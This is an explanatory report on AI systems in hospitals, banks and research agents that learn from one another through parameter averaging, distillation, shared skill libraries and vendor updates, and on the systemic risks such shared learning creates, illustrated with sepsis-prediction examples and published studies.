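# AI systems that learn from one another across institutions, and the systemic risks of shared learning

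## What it means for AI systems in different institutions to learn from one another

Shared learning is any arrangement in which what one institution's AI system learns changes how another's behaves. Hospitals use it to train models that read scans or predict complications, and pharmaceutical companies use it in drug research. The participating institutions, called members, usually join because none of them sees enough cases alone. Sharing can spread mistakes as well as useful knowledge, and systems that have learned the same things may fail in the same situations.

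Ten hospitals might each want an early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At first, each works alone. Its engineers choose a model, which here means a program that uses a patient's measurements to estimate the probability of sepsis. How the model calculates this estimate depends on its parameters, numerical settings that determine, for instance, how much a fast heart rate counts when the patient's temperature is normal. To set the parameters, a computer trains the model by running it on thousands of past patients whose outcomes the hospital knows, comparing each prediction with what happened, and adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. The parameter values at the end of training are what the model has learned.

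Shi, Li and Cai (2026), in *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, call this local training and note that it often leaves a hospital with too little data for an accurate model. Cost and privacy rules make it hard to solve this by pooling all ten hospitals' records, as Boutros (2026) points out in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*. Instead, each hospital keeps its records and sends its model's parameters to a central computer, which averages the ten sets and returns the result to every hospital. A warning in the seventh hospital then depends partly on patients treated in the second. This method is called federated learning. AI systems can also learn from one another through a skill library, a shared store of written lessons and procedures that they add to and draw on.

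A real case similar to the ten hospitals comes from Styria, a federal state of Austria. Veeranki, Hayn and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of random-forest based federated ensemble learning algorithms*, trained a separate model in each of eleven hospital networks to predict delirium, an acute confusion that often begins during a hospital stay, then combined the models by averaging their predictions. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with delirium above a random patient without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The single-network models scored between 0.633 and 0.829. A plain average of all eleven scored 0.794, below the best single network. Weighting each network by the number of delirium cases in its data raised the score to 0.843, close to the 0.855 of a model trained on all the records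 together.

Under the best-scoring weighting scheme, one network holds about 47% of the vote on every patient in the other ten, because it supplied 4,197 of the 8,900 delirium cases. If its staff had recorded delirium badly, the errors would have carried over to all the other networks. The study is also not quite an example of shared learning between institutions, because all eleven networks belong to one regional provider and keep their records in one information system. The researchers treated them as separate to imitate a collaboration, and tested the result on past records.

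### Three arrangements that look alike

Suppose the ten hospitals had simply bought the same sepsis model from one company. They would not be learning from one another, because knowledge would pass only from the vendor to its customers, and nothing that happened in the second hospital would change a warning in the seventh. A visitor would notice no difference, though, because all ten sites would still run the same software and raise the same alarms.

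Or suppose each of the ten hospitals trained its own model and did not share it, but all of them rented computing power from the same cloud company. The models may have little in common and make mistakes on different patients. A failure at the company's data centre would still stop all ten at once.

All these hospitals are exposed to a single event that affects everyone, such as a flaw in the jointly trained model, a bad update from the vendor or a power failure at the cloud company. Shared learning also lets a fault that begins inside one member enter the other members' models. Mislabelled records in the second hospital, or an intruder on its training computer, change the parameters it sends, and the averaging step passes the change on to nine other hospitals. A hospital that only buys a vendor's model cannot spread faults to the vendor's other customers in this way, however badly it keeps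 its records.

A formula from Song, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Networked AI*, makes the difference exact. They write the next state of system $i$ as

$$s_i(t+1) = \mathcal{H}_i\big(s_i(t),\ \mathcal{Z}_i(t),\ \mathcal{E}(t),\ u_i(t)\big)$$

Here $s_i(t)$ is the system's present state, including its parameters, $\mathcal{Z}_i(t)$ is what reaches it from its neighbours, $\mathcal{E}(t)$ is the environment that all the systems face, $u_i(t)$ is a control signal from above, and $\mathcal{H}_i$ is the rule that turns these into the next state. In shared learning, $\mathcal{Z}_i$ affects the next state. Hospitals that buy one vendor's model face a similar environment and receive the same updates from above, but their $\mathcal{Z}_i$ is empty. Song and colleagues propose mixed populations of AI agents (systems that act on their own and do more than make predictions) that keep learning from one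 another while in use, under a layer of controls meant to keep the whole stable. This is more ambitious than ten hospitals averaging parameters, and they discuss mostly its benefits.

Real projects often mix these arrangements. Deutsche Telekom's *Sovereign connectivity for medical research* (2026) describes a service in which hospitals train a model locally and send the parameters to a cloud in Germany, where Apheris, a company that runs federated networks, combines them. Those hospitals would learn from one another and also depend on one computing provider. The Khaleej Times' *'We want to redefine surgery'* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi has connected 60 operating rooms, some of them in competing hospital groups, to a platform from Johnson and Johnson. The platform gathers surgical video, looks for patterns linked to bleeding and other complications, and alerts surgeons during operations.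 It collects recordings instead of parameters, and one vendor runs it, but the hospitals are still learning from one another if an alert in one depends on operations in another. More generally, when a vendor retrains its model on what customers send back, those customers are taking part in shared learning, whether or not they realize it.

### What most of the evidence is about

Much of the published work on AI and systemic risk concerns institutions that use the same model, or similar ones, and says little about members that learn from one another. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), on American banks, is a clear example. It defines "algorithmic coupling" as correlation between two banks' AI-driven decisions that comes from shared designs, training data or vendors. In simplified notation, its formula is

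$$\rho_{ij} = b_{ij} + \delta\, a_i a_j v_{ij}$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between the decisions of banks $i$ and $j$, and $b_{ij}$ is its baseline level. The terms $a_i$ and $a_j$ stand for the two banks' adoption of AI, $v_{ij}$ for the overlap between their vendors, and $\delta$ for the strength of the effect. The added correlation is zero unless both banks have adopted AI and their vendors overlap. The formula has no term for what one bank's system learned from the other's.

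In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity, similarly model a fleet of agents built on one foundation model, a large general-purpose model that many applications share. In their theory, the shared model sets a minimum for the average loss in the fleet's worst outcomes, and adding more agents does not lower it. They treat contagion separately, as something that spreads through agents' dependence on each other. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes the related point, without mathematics, that agents at different firms may settle on the same strategies without any arrangement to do so if their training data overlap and their foundation models are similar.

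Findings about common models apply to shared learning to the extent that members end up with similar models. If all ten hospitals run the averaged sepsis model unchanged, they share one model, and the findings apply almost directly. If each hospital then trains its copy further on its own patients, the models diverge again, and someone has to measure by how much. Studies of a common model are much weaker evidence on how a fault passes from one member's training data into another member's decisions, because most of them don't examine that step.

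The large literature on shared learning is mainly about accuracy, and much of it rests on simulation. One of the 68 cancer-imaging studies that Shi and colleagues reviewed reported better results as the number of participating institutions rose from 50 to 100. It used a public set of brain scans that, according to the reviewers' description of another study, came from 13 institutions, so most of the 100 were presumably simulated by dividing up that set. The review *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* found 22 studies on heart disease, of which nine used real data from several sites and eight relied mainly on simulated institutions. Researchers who divide one data set decide how the parts differ, so they are unlikely to encounter the unexpected changes that happen in a live network, such as a hospital replacing its laboratory equipment without telling anyone.

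### Systemic risk and the routes to it

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system, not just some of its members, fails to perform its function. The idea comes from finance, where it has never had a settled definition. The European Central Bank's *The Concept of Systemic Risk* (2009), published after the 2008 crash, describes it as the risk of a strong "systemic event", in which important institutions fail or markets stop working. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and identifies four recurring features: harm on a large scale, harm to the collective that can exceed the sum of individual harms, possible irreversibility, and cascades that nobody can fully predict.

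By this standard, a single hospital whose model misses sepsis has a safety problem but not a systemic one. Even if ten hospitals each missed a few patients, on different days and for different reasons, the region's health system would still function. The risk becomes systemic when hospitals across the region stop catching sepsis in the same week and no neighbouring hospital has a working alarm that would expose the failure.

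One cause of such a failure is a common shock, a single event that hits many members at once without spreading between them. For example, a late frost can kill the blossom in every orchard in a valley. For the hospitals, it could be a new virus whose patients look unlike any in the training records, so that ten copies of the averaged model make errors on them at the same time.

Contagion is the spread of a fault or loss from one member to another. The mislabelled records in the second hospital become contagious once the averaging step carries their effect to the other nine. Isolating the first affected member can stop contagion, but separating members does not protect them from a common exposure, which reaches each of them directly. Nagaraj and Lee reach the same conclusion in their model, where dividing the fleet into segments helps against contagion but does not change the loss from the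 common exposure.

The remaining route is a feedback loop, in which the outputs of AI systems alter the records that systems later learn from. For example, if a guide ranks restaurants by their number of diners, people follow the guide, and the next year's count confirms the ranking regardless of the quality of the food. In the hospitals, an alarm may lead doctors to give antibiotics early, which prevents sepsis in some patients. If those patients' records enter the next round of training as false alarms, the model learns to treat the same warning signs as harmless. This can also happen at a single hospital that trains its own model, but shared learning spreads the error to all ten, and there may be no hospital left whose records are unaffected by the model and could reveal the error.

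The ECB's list of three is slightly different. It includes contagion and widespread outside shocks, but replaces the data loop with the unravelling of imbalances that have built up over time. Its example is a lending boom, in which investment produces income that pays for more investment while people neglect the growing risk. In the data loop, trouble also builds up from within, but as errors in the records rather than debt. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) applies the financial list to trading agents that run on language models. Earlier research on monoculture, the reliance of many decision-makers on one model or on models with shared parts, had mostly looked at one-off decisions. The paper's agents all update a shared state, so errors can compound from one round to the next. The routes can also work together, as the ECB observes that banks weakened by a common shock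 are more vulnerable to contagion.

### Two classifications

Two recent schemes sort the systemic risks of AI, and shared learning does not fit neatly into either. Hacker and colleagues sort by where the failure arises, on four levels:

- a single model that very many organisations rely on;
- several models that fail in step, for example because institutions trained them on similar data;
- a model inside a large platform, such as a recommendation system whose effects on users feed back into what it recommends;
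- a model inside an institution's own procedures, such as predictive policing that writes past bias into where officers go next.

The ten hospitals would be on the first level while they all run the averaged model, and nearer the second once each has adapted its copy. If doctors start ordering tests only when the alarm sounds, the hospitals are on the fourth level as well. The scheme is useful because it focuses on a model's position rather than its power. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the "high-impact capabilities" behind systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Hacker and colleagues object that such a threshold may overlook smaller systems deep inside critical infrastructure. A modest sepsis model that a whole region depends on would be one such system.

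Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, start instead from interactions between AI systems and list 17 risks in seven categories. They also consider when risks arise. "Start-up risks" come from early and possibly wrong decisions that later ones reinforce, while "limit risks" emerge only after the systems have interacted long enough to settle into a bad pattern. One limit risk is a decline in quality when systems supply one another with training data, which is close to the data loop above. Another is strong coupling, in which agents amplify errors because they rely on each other too readily. Darius and colleagues distinguish this from agents reaching the same wrong decision independently, which is almost the same distinction as the one between shared learning and buying from a common vendor.

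Some of the 17 risks listed by Darius and colleagues are based on experiments. In an experiment by Ashery and colleagues, agents derived from the same language model played a naming game, and the whole population adopted a minority's convention once that minority reached a critical size. Other risks come from two imagined settings, an electricity grid run partly by AI agents and a welfare system in which agents pass on judgements about applicants. Darius and colleagues call their method exploratory and do not estimate how often any of the risks would occur.

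## How learned knowledge passes between institutions

What one hospital's sepsis model has learned can reach another hospital as parameters, a list of the model's predictions, written advice, program code, or part of a vendor's software update. The form matters most when something goes wrong, because it determines whether staff at the receiving hospital can see what they have received and whether anyone can remove it.

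### Parameter averaging

The standard method of federated learning is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed it for phones, so that a keyboard could suggest better words without Google collecting what people typed. Hospital networks are far smaller. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) points out that in FLamby, a set of seven healthcare data sets that researchers use to compare methods, each federation has between two and six institutions. One round of training goes the same way in both settings:

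1. A central server sends the current model to the members, or to some of them.
2. Each member trains its copy on its own records, often going through them several times.
3. Each member sends its new parameters back.
4. The server averages them, giving members with more cases more weight, and the result is the starting model for the next round.

For each parameter, the server computes

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

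Here $w_{t+1}$ is the new common value, $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the value member $k$ sends back, $n_k$ is the number of cases at member $k$, and $n$ is the total number of cases across all $K$ members.

Suppose three hospitals have 600, 300 and 100 patients, and one parameter sets how strongly a fast heart rate raises the estimated risk of sepsis. After local training its value is 0.50 at the first hospital, 0.20 at the second and −0.40 at the third. Perhaps the third hospital specializes in heart-rhythm disorders, and most of its patients with racing hearts have no infection. The server computes

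$$0.6 \times 0.50 + 0.3 \times 0.20 + 0.1 \times (-0.40) = 0.32$$

and all three hospitals receive 0.32. At the third hospital a fast heart rate now raises the estimate, although its own records point the other way. It will pull the value down again in the next round, but with a tenth of the vote it will lose again.

A small weight in the average limits a member's influence only if the values it sends are in the normal range. If a software error made the third hospital send −40 instead of −0.40, the average would be −3.64, and all three models would treat a racing heart as strong evidence against sepsis. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* notes that because the average is a weighted sum, one corrupted member can move it by any amount. Other ways of combining updates can limit this effect.

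Real networks can be even more lopsided than the example. In *Federated Learning for Multi-Center Sepsis Early Prediction with Privacy-Preserving*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied federated averaging to past records of abdominal surgery patients from three large Chinese hospitals. The hospitals had 371, 58 and 24 training cases, so the largest had 82% of the weight in the average and the smallest had 5%. All 24 patients from the smallest hospital had sepsis, so a model trained only on them could get a perfect score by predicting sepsis for everyone. This hospital's updates would shift the common model toward that prediction, but only slightly, because the largest hospital has far more weight. None of the 195 test patients came from the smallest hospital, so the study can't show whether the common model works there.

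A member's influence can also depend on who else takes part in a round. *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists* (Denissen, Laton and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained across connected computers in Brussels, Greifswald and Prague. The model uses brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis to estimate their scores on a test of mental speed. In each round, the server averaged the models from only two of the three members. Brussels had 96 scans, Greifswald 756 and Prague 2,424, so Brussels had about 11% of the weight in a round with Greifswald and about 4% in a round with Prague.

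Averaging has a firm mathematical justification in one special case. Suppose each member makes a single small adjustment, based on all its records, before it reports back. Let $g_k$ be the gradient at member $k$, meaning the direction in which changing the parameters would increase the error on that member's records fastest, and let $\eta$ be the size of the adjustment. Then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,(w_t - \eta\, g_k) \;=\; w_t - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

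The sum on the right is the gradient for all the records together, so the server gets exactly what it would have got by pooling the records and making one adjustment.

Training this way takes a very large number of rounds. McMahan and colleagues cut that number by a factor of 10 to 100 by letting each member make many adjustments between reports. The equality then no longer holds, because each copy adjusts to its own member's records between reports. This does little harm if the members' cases are alike. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026) warns that in medical imaging they often aren't, and that the common model may then train poorly.

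Members also need to start from the same model. McMahan and colleagues tested this by training pairs of small neural networks to recognize handwritten digits, each network on its own 600 images. When the two networks started from different random parameters, their average performed badly. When they started from the same random parameters, the average did better on the full set of training images than either network alone. The likely reason is that a parameter has no fixed meaning. One network may use a parameter to detect the curve of a 6, while another uses the parameter in the same position to detect the stroke of a 7, so averaging them mixes unrelated things. Starting from the same parameters keeps the positions roughly matched. Hospitals therefore can't average the models they already own, unless those models had a common start, and can't average models of different design at all.

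The exchange can be an ordinary file transfer. In Denissen and colleagues' network, each transmission consists of a model file and a short text file that signals the end of the transfer. *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026) describes a German and a Dutch research network whose firewalls kept their computers from communicating directly. The German side uploaded its parameters to a cloud storage service, and a program on the Dutch side fetched them and passed them to the server.

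These files may not be safe to publish, even though a person who opened one would learn very little. The model in Denissen and colleagues' study has 11,243,649 parameters, none of which alone means "patients like this are at risk". But McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple word-counting model, whose updates can reveal exactly which words a user typed. Tian and colleagues simulated an attacker who had taken over the server and tried to work out which patients had sepsis. They report an average error of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1 and conclude that the attack fails. This is weak support, because an attacker who guessed "no sepsis" for everyone would have had an average error of about 0.3.

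Withdrawing a contribution is harder than reading it. Suppose the second hospital discovers after twenty rounds that its staff had mislabelled hundreds of records. By then its errors have affected the common model and everything the other hospitals have computed since the first round, because each of them kept training from the altered model. The sure remedy is to go back to a version saved before the errors and train again without them, but federated averaging doesn't require anyone to keep a record of earlier rounds. McMahan and colleagues recommend discarding updates once the server has applied them, and note that the server doesn't need to know who sent which one. These practices protect privacy but make it harder to trace a fault to its source.

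### Learning without a central server

Members can also exchange what they have learned directly. An early method of this kind is CoLLA, short for Collective Lifelong Learning Algorithm, which Rostami, Kim and colleagues (2018) presented in *Multi-Agent Distributed Lifelong Learning for Collective Knowledge Acquisition*. It has no server, and its members do not end up with the same model. Each member faces its own series of prediction tasks and builds the model for task $t$ as

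$$\theta^{(t)} = L\, s^{(t)}$$

The matrix $L$ is the member's knowledge base. Its columns are patterns that are useful in many tasks. The vector $s^{(t)}$ gives the weight of each pattern in the model for task $t$. The method pushes most of these weights to zero, so each model uses only a few patterns. Members send $L$ to their neighbours but do not share $s^{(t)}$ or their data.

After each new task, neighbours exchange their knowledge bases several times and adjust them until they agree. For every pair of neighbours $i$ and $j$, the method keeps a running record $Z$ of their disagreement and updates it after each exchange:

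$$Z \leftarrow Z + \rho\,(L_i - L_j)$$

The constant $\rho$ sets how fast the record $Z$ grows. If the difference between two knowledge bases persists, $Z$ grows and pulls them together more strongly in the next exchange. Knowledge reaches distant members through the members in between, and a fault would spread the same way.

In one experiment, Rostami and colleagues trained two agents to detect land mines using radar data from 29 regions. One agent's data came only from regions with vegetation, and the other's came only from desert. Federated averaging would have given both agents the same model for all terrain, whereas CoLLA lets them share the building blocks and combine them differently. The heart hospital in the earlier example would benefit from this because it could give a weight of zero to a block that links fast heart rates to infection. But a defective block would affect every task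 that draws on it, at every member.

Rostami and colleagues also prove, under some technical assumptions, that the knowledge base stabilizes. After $T$ tasks, the next task can change it by at most an amount proportional to $1/(T+1)$. This stability is desirable while conditions stay the same, but if a new disease appeared after a thousand tasks, the knowledge base would incorporate it slowly. The method also requires all members to work in step and in a fixed order, which is difficult for independent hospitals. Later work, including *Decentralized Federated Averaging* (2021), removes the server from federated averaging itself.

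Shared knowledge is little easier to read or withdraw in CoLLA than with averaging. The building blocks are columns of numbers, and each member adds finished tasks to running totals so that it doesn't have to store the old data. When a member leaves the network, it takes its data with it, but its influence remains in its neighbours' knowledge bases.

### Distillation

Distillation moves knowledge between models without moving any parameters. One model, the teacher, makes predictions for a set of cases, and another model, the student, trains to make the same predictions. If $q(x)$ is the teacher's probability of sepsis for patient $x$ and $p(x)$ is the student's, training reduces

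$$-\sum_{x} \Big[\, q(x)\log p(x) + \big(1-q(x)\big)\log\big(1-p(x)\big) \Big]$$

which is smallest when $p(x) = q(x)$ for every patient.

The teacher model's predictions can be more informative than the patients' actual outcomes. Suppose two patients have nearly the same fever, pulse and blood pressure, but only one develops sepsis. Their outcomes are recorded as 1 and 0. A good teacher might instead predict 0.70 and 0.60, and from these two numbers the student model can learn that the patients are similar and that both are at high risk. Without the teacher, the student might need hundreds of yes-or-no outcomes to learn this.

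In distillation, the models can differ completely in design as long as they take the same kind of input and produce the same kind of output. A neural network with millions of parameters can learn from a set of decision trees, which has no comparable parameters. Distillation could also compress the eleven models of the Styrian delirium project into one. It would suit the mixed networks that Song and colleagues propose, whose language models, image recognizers and small models on local devices have no common set of parameters to average. Some of the learning in these networks is meant to come from "pseudo-labels", training labels that the systems generate while in use.

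Hospitals could run a federation by sharing only predictions. Each would score the same set of cases, a server would average the scores, and each hospital would train its own model towards the average. If three hospitals' models gave a patient scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, all three would move towards 0.6. The models would still differ in design, but their predictions would increasingly agree, including when they are wrong. A group of institutions that runs models of different designs may therefore be less diverse than it appears.

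Errors pass through predictions as easily as knowledge does. Suppose doctors in the teacher's hospital tend to record sepsis after surgery under another diagnosis, and the teacher has learned to give surgical patients a sepsis risk of 0.05. The student will copy these low estimates without receiving any of the faulty records, so checking its own training data for mislabelled patients will not reveal the cause. What the student learns from the teacher also depends on which cases the teacher scores. If none are newborns, the student gets little direct instruction about newborns, whether accurate or inaccurate.

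A person can read each prediction, and a doctor who saw a prediction of 0.05 for a very sick patient might object, but the rule behind the predictions stays hidden. The teacher's owner can stop supplying predictions at any time, but the student keeps what it has already learned. Anyone who can run the teacher on enough cases can collect its predictions, so the owner may not know that a student exists.

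### Shared memories and skills

AI agents that run on language models can also learn without any change to their parameters. They write down what they learn, and other agents read it. The evidence comes from research systems in games and puzzles, so it shows how the mechanism works but not how it would affect hospitals or banks.

*CoMIC* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name in which small language models act as local agents on tasks such as stacking blocks in a given order and playing text adventures, while a larger model in the cloud reviews the results. Whenever a local agent finishes one step of a task, it uploads a record of its goal, what it saw, what it did and what happened. The cloud model, called the critic, writes a summary with suggestions and rates its own confidence. The system groups the accepted summaries by step, such as putting the red block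 on the blue one, and the cloud turns each group into a short piece of guidance. When a local agent gets stuck on a matching step, the system adds the guidance to its prompt, the text that the model reads before it acts.

A note enters the store only if its score is high enough. The score starts from the critic's stated confidence and loses 0.1 if the critic needed a second attempt with extra context, and another 0.1 if the record was very short. Notes on a weak agent's work need 0.75 to pass, and notes on a stronger agent's work need 0.60. The score doesn't reflect any test of the advice, so a confident misreading can get in. Agents can ignore guidance that conflicts with what they see, which gives some protection. They acknowledged 71% of the guidance when they all ran on the same small model. After a stronger model joined, the share fell to 40%, apparently because the stronger model's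 experience led to more abstract advice. Sharing among the weak agents raised average progress through the tasks to 16%, from 12% for agents working alone, but lowered it on three of the five kinds of task.

OpenKAGE, from Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), treats advice and code differently. Groups of three agents play the video game Minecraft, each in its own copy of the same world. Each agent keeps a private diary of places and events, and stores general lessons separately. For example, one agent records in its diary that water washed away part of a wheat crop, and the matching lesson is to dig a separate lower pit to prevent flooding. Every two game days, a language model merges the three agents' lessons into a shared collection. It combines duplicates, records when several agents have reached the same conclusion, and checks whether contradictory lessons apply under different conditions,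 such as day and night. It also includes claims made by only one agent, which await confirmation.

Merging appears to help. When agents shared their lessons word for word instead, none of 30 obtained obsidian, a material that takes a long chain of steps to get, compared with 6 of 30 in the full system. Yuan and colleagues caution that ten runs per version are too few to establish which component makes the difference. Merging also makes errors harder to trace, because the system deletes the agents' own drafts once it has merged them, and the resulting text does not link back to the events behind it. A note that several agents confirmed a lesson may also be weaker evidence than it seems. The agents in a group run on the same language model and read the same shared collection, so an agent could "confirm" a lesson it had picked up from the others.

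Skills, which are short programs for tasks such as digging a tunnel, spread without any rewriting. On the second day, an agent named Carol wrote a program for climbing to the surface by a staircase. All three agents used it from the third day, and by day 30 it had finished without an error 114 times, including 81 times when one of the other two agents called it. Some of those runs may still not have done what the agent wanted. Across the experiments, between 62% and 65% of all skill calls used a program that another agent had written.

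The other agents run Carol's program from her library rather than receiving copies. They reach it through a shared register that they can read but not change, and only Carol can revise or retire the program. Reports of failures go back to her overnight. If she repairs the program, everyone has the new version the next morning, and if she retires it, nobody can call it any more. Of these arrangements, only this one lets an author withdraw a contribution cleanly and in one place. But a bad revision spreads as quickly as a repair, and since programs can call other programs, retiring one may break those that depend on it.

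People can read both the lessons and the code, which Yuan and colleagues count as an advantage over averaged parameters. The agents mostly don't read the code. They see one line for each of the 20 skills with the best records, plus a few that match the current goal, and call skills by name. By day 30 an agent could call about 130 skills, about 44 of which it had written. If a hospital's agents joined such a library, they would run other institutions' programs on the hospital's systems, and someone would have to read those programs first.

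Text also passes easily between different models. Yuan and colleagues gave the lessons and skills of one group of agents to a new group that ran on a weaker language model from another company. The new agents died less often than agents that started with nothing. A misleading lesson could presumably transfer the same way, so replacing the underlying model would not remove it.

### Updates from a vendor

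Many institutions get their AI systems from a vendor, as hospitals did with the sepsis model from Epic, an American maker of patient-record software. If the vendor also learns from its customers, they may send it full records or only corrections, such as a note that a doctor dismissed an alarm and the patient turned out to be fine. The vendor then retrains the model, tests it and releases the new version to all its customers. As in CoMIC, experience goes up and guidance comes down, but here a company decides what to include.

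The vendor may use any of the other channels inside its product. It can average parameters collected from customers, distil a large model into a small one that fits on hospital computers, or maintain a library of skills for its agents. This channel differs from the others because one organization controls the combining step and has commercial reasons to keep the details private. A customer usually sees the new version and some notes about it, but may not know which other customers contributed or whether their patients resemble its own.

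Central control lets the vendor restore the previous version for everyone when a release goes wrong. Customers can't do this themselves if the model runs on the vendor's computers. Restoring an old version doesn't necessarily remove one customer's influence, though. If a hospital leaves and demands its records back, the vendor can delete the files, but the records will still influence the model's parameters until the vendor retrains it without them. Before sending any data, an institution that wants this influence removed when it leaves would need a contract that requires retraining.

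The practical differences between the four channels are as follows.

| Channel | What members send | What the receiver does with it | Can a person read it? | Can anyone withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter averaging | Parameters or changes to them | Replaces its model, or adjusts its own towards its neighbours' | No, though some private data may leak | Only by retraining from an earlier version |
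| Distillation | Predictions for a set of cases | Trains its own model to match them | Each prediction, but not the rule behind them | The owner can stop supplying them, but the student keeps what it learned |
| Shared memories and skills | Written lessons and programs | Adds lessons to the agent's prompt and runs the programs | Yes | Programs easily, merged lessons only in part |
| Vendor updates | Records, corrections or parameters | Installs or connects to the new version | Release notes at most | The vendor can restore an old version; removing one customer's influence takes retraining |

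## What members gain from shared learning, and which members gain

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argues that AI systems can learn a great deal from one another. In brains and brain-like hardware, he says, knowledge passes from an older learner to a younger one only by imitation, which is slow. Digital computers can run thousands of exact copies of one model. Each copy can study a different data set, and averaging the changes in their weights (parameters) lets every copy benefit from what the others learned. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

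The argument depends on three conditions, but Hinton states only the first, that the copies must be identical. Their tasks must also be compatible, so that a change that helps one copy doesn't harm another, and their connections must be fast enough to carry the changes. A company that trains a chatbot in its own data centre can meet all three because it chooses the model, the data and the network.

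Separate institutions can use identical models by agreeing on the same design and starting point. Bandwidth is not much of an obstacle for models of moderate size. In *Federated CT foundation models for multi-center detection of lymph node metastasis*, Bhalla, Dueñas Gaviria and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 18.9 million parameters across three German hospitals. Each hospital exchanged 144 megabytes per round, so even 40 rounds came to less than 6 gigabytes. A language model with 70 billion parameters would need about 140 gigabytes in each direction for every round. In a project funded by the US National Cancer Institute, four American centres will start from the same medical language model, MedGemma, and limit transfers by exchanging only adapters, small sets of extra parameters that each centre trains on its own data (NCI, 2026).

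Firewalls and slow computers can cause more delay than the size of the files. Schoenpflug, Bagan Benavides and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating real-world challenges*, connected two institutions in Zurich and a company site in California to train models that analyse slides of skin cancer. They spent several weeks finding suitable computers and places for them on the networks. One model then took 25 days to train, partly because the others had to wait for the slowest member.

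Having compatible tasks is the hardest condition for members to meet. Two hospitals that agree to use the same model to predict sepsis can still differ in their patients, their equipment and how their staff record a diagnosis.

### An experiment with 102 tasks

Ge, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning*, avoided the compatibility problem by keeping what agents learned in separate modules instead of averaging it. They collected 102 sets of images, with about two million training images in total, and made each set a separate task, such as telling flower species apart. Every agent had the same image-recognition network, whose 22.9 million parameters stayed fixed. For each task, an agent trained only a small module that worked on top of this network, then sent a copy to all the other agents, which stored it alongside their existing modules. It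 also sent information about the task's images so that the others could work out which module to use for a new image.

Afterwards, every agent could perform all 102 tasks, with an average accuracy between 67% and 72% depending on the version of the method. USC's Viterbi School of Engineering reports that 102 agents with one task each would cut the learning time by a factor of 101.5. Ge and colleagues calculated this figure by counting arithmetic operations instead of measuring time, assuming that sending one byte is equivalent to 1,000 operations.

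Sharing gave each agent more skills in less time but did not make any agent more accurate. A single agent that learned all 102 tasks in sequence reached the same accuracy, because a copied module works as well as the original. Accuracy on the early tasks fell a little as modules accumulated and agents more often picked the wrong one. With all 102 modules, agents picked the right one for 85% to 87% of images.

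Ten hospitals that all treat sepsis, by contrast, share one task that each wants to do better. In a smaller experiment closer to their situation, Ge and colleagues gave an agent a new task but let it start from the parameters of a similar task that it or another agent had already learned. Knowing the rooms of a house, for example, might help it recognize other indoor scenes. This head start usually helped most when the agent had little data of its own. In one pair of tasks, it raised accuracy from 0.86 to 0.89 with all the training images available, and from 0.52 to 0.71 with only three images per category. In three other pairs, the gain with three images was 0.13, 0.05 and zero.

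### Gains by size of hospital

Hospitals show a similar pattern. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) used the records of 17,022 patients tested for COVID-19 at 21 Brazilian hospitals between March and August 2020. Its models took 22 items, such as age, temperature and blood counts, and predicted which patients would die. Each hospital set aside a fifth of its patients to compare the shared model with one trained only at that hospital.

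They report the difference in AUC, also called AUROC. A rise from 0.70 to 0.76 would mean the model ranks 76 in 100 random pairs of patients correctly instead of 70.

The average AUC rose by 0.0018 for logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted measurements. It rose by 0.0599 for a small neural network and by 0.0528 for a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. The server averaged parameters for the first two models. For the forest, it pooled 550 trees, with each hospital contributing in proportion to its number of patients. Logistic regression probably gained so little because it had only about two dozen parameters, which a few hundred patients may be enough to set.

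The statistically significant gains were concentrated in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. The smallest hospital, with 86 patients, gained 0.3682 with the random forest. If every hospital counts equally, it accounts for a third of the average gain, and the other 20 averaged about 0.037. Its gain is also very uncertain. A fifth of its patients is 17 people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.63. The interval includes zero for most of the 21 hospitals.

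The comparison may also overstate what a small hospital gains. Wichmann and colleagues used the same neural network design everywhere and did little to tune it, and a neural network trained on about 69 patients is likely to perform poorly. A sensible hospital of that size would choose a simpler model if it worked alone, so the fair comparison is with the best model it could have trained on its own data.

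Some hospitals did worse with the shared models. At the Hospital Estadual de Luziânia, the shared neural network's AUC was 0.0884 lower than the local one's. The two largest hospitals did slightly better with their own logistic regression and their own neural network than with the shared versions.

Ren, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications*, used far more data, with records of 79,850 operations at one Florida hospital and 28,636 at another in the same university system. They trained models to predict nine complications, including sepsis and death, on earlier operations and tested them on later ones, which is closer to real use than a random split. The shared models were about as good as the best local models. Each hospital apparently had enough operations of its own that sharing added little to these predictions.

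### Gains by similarity

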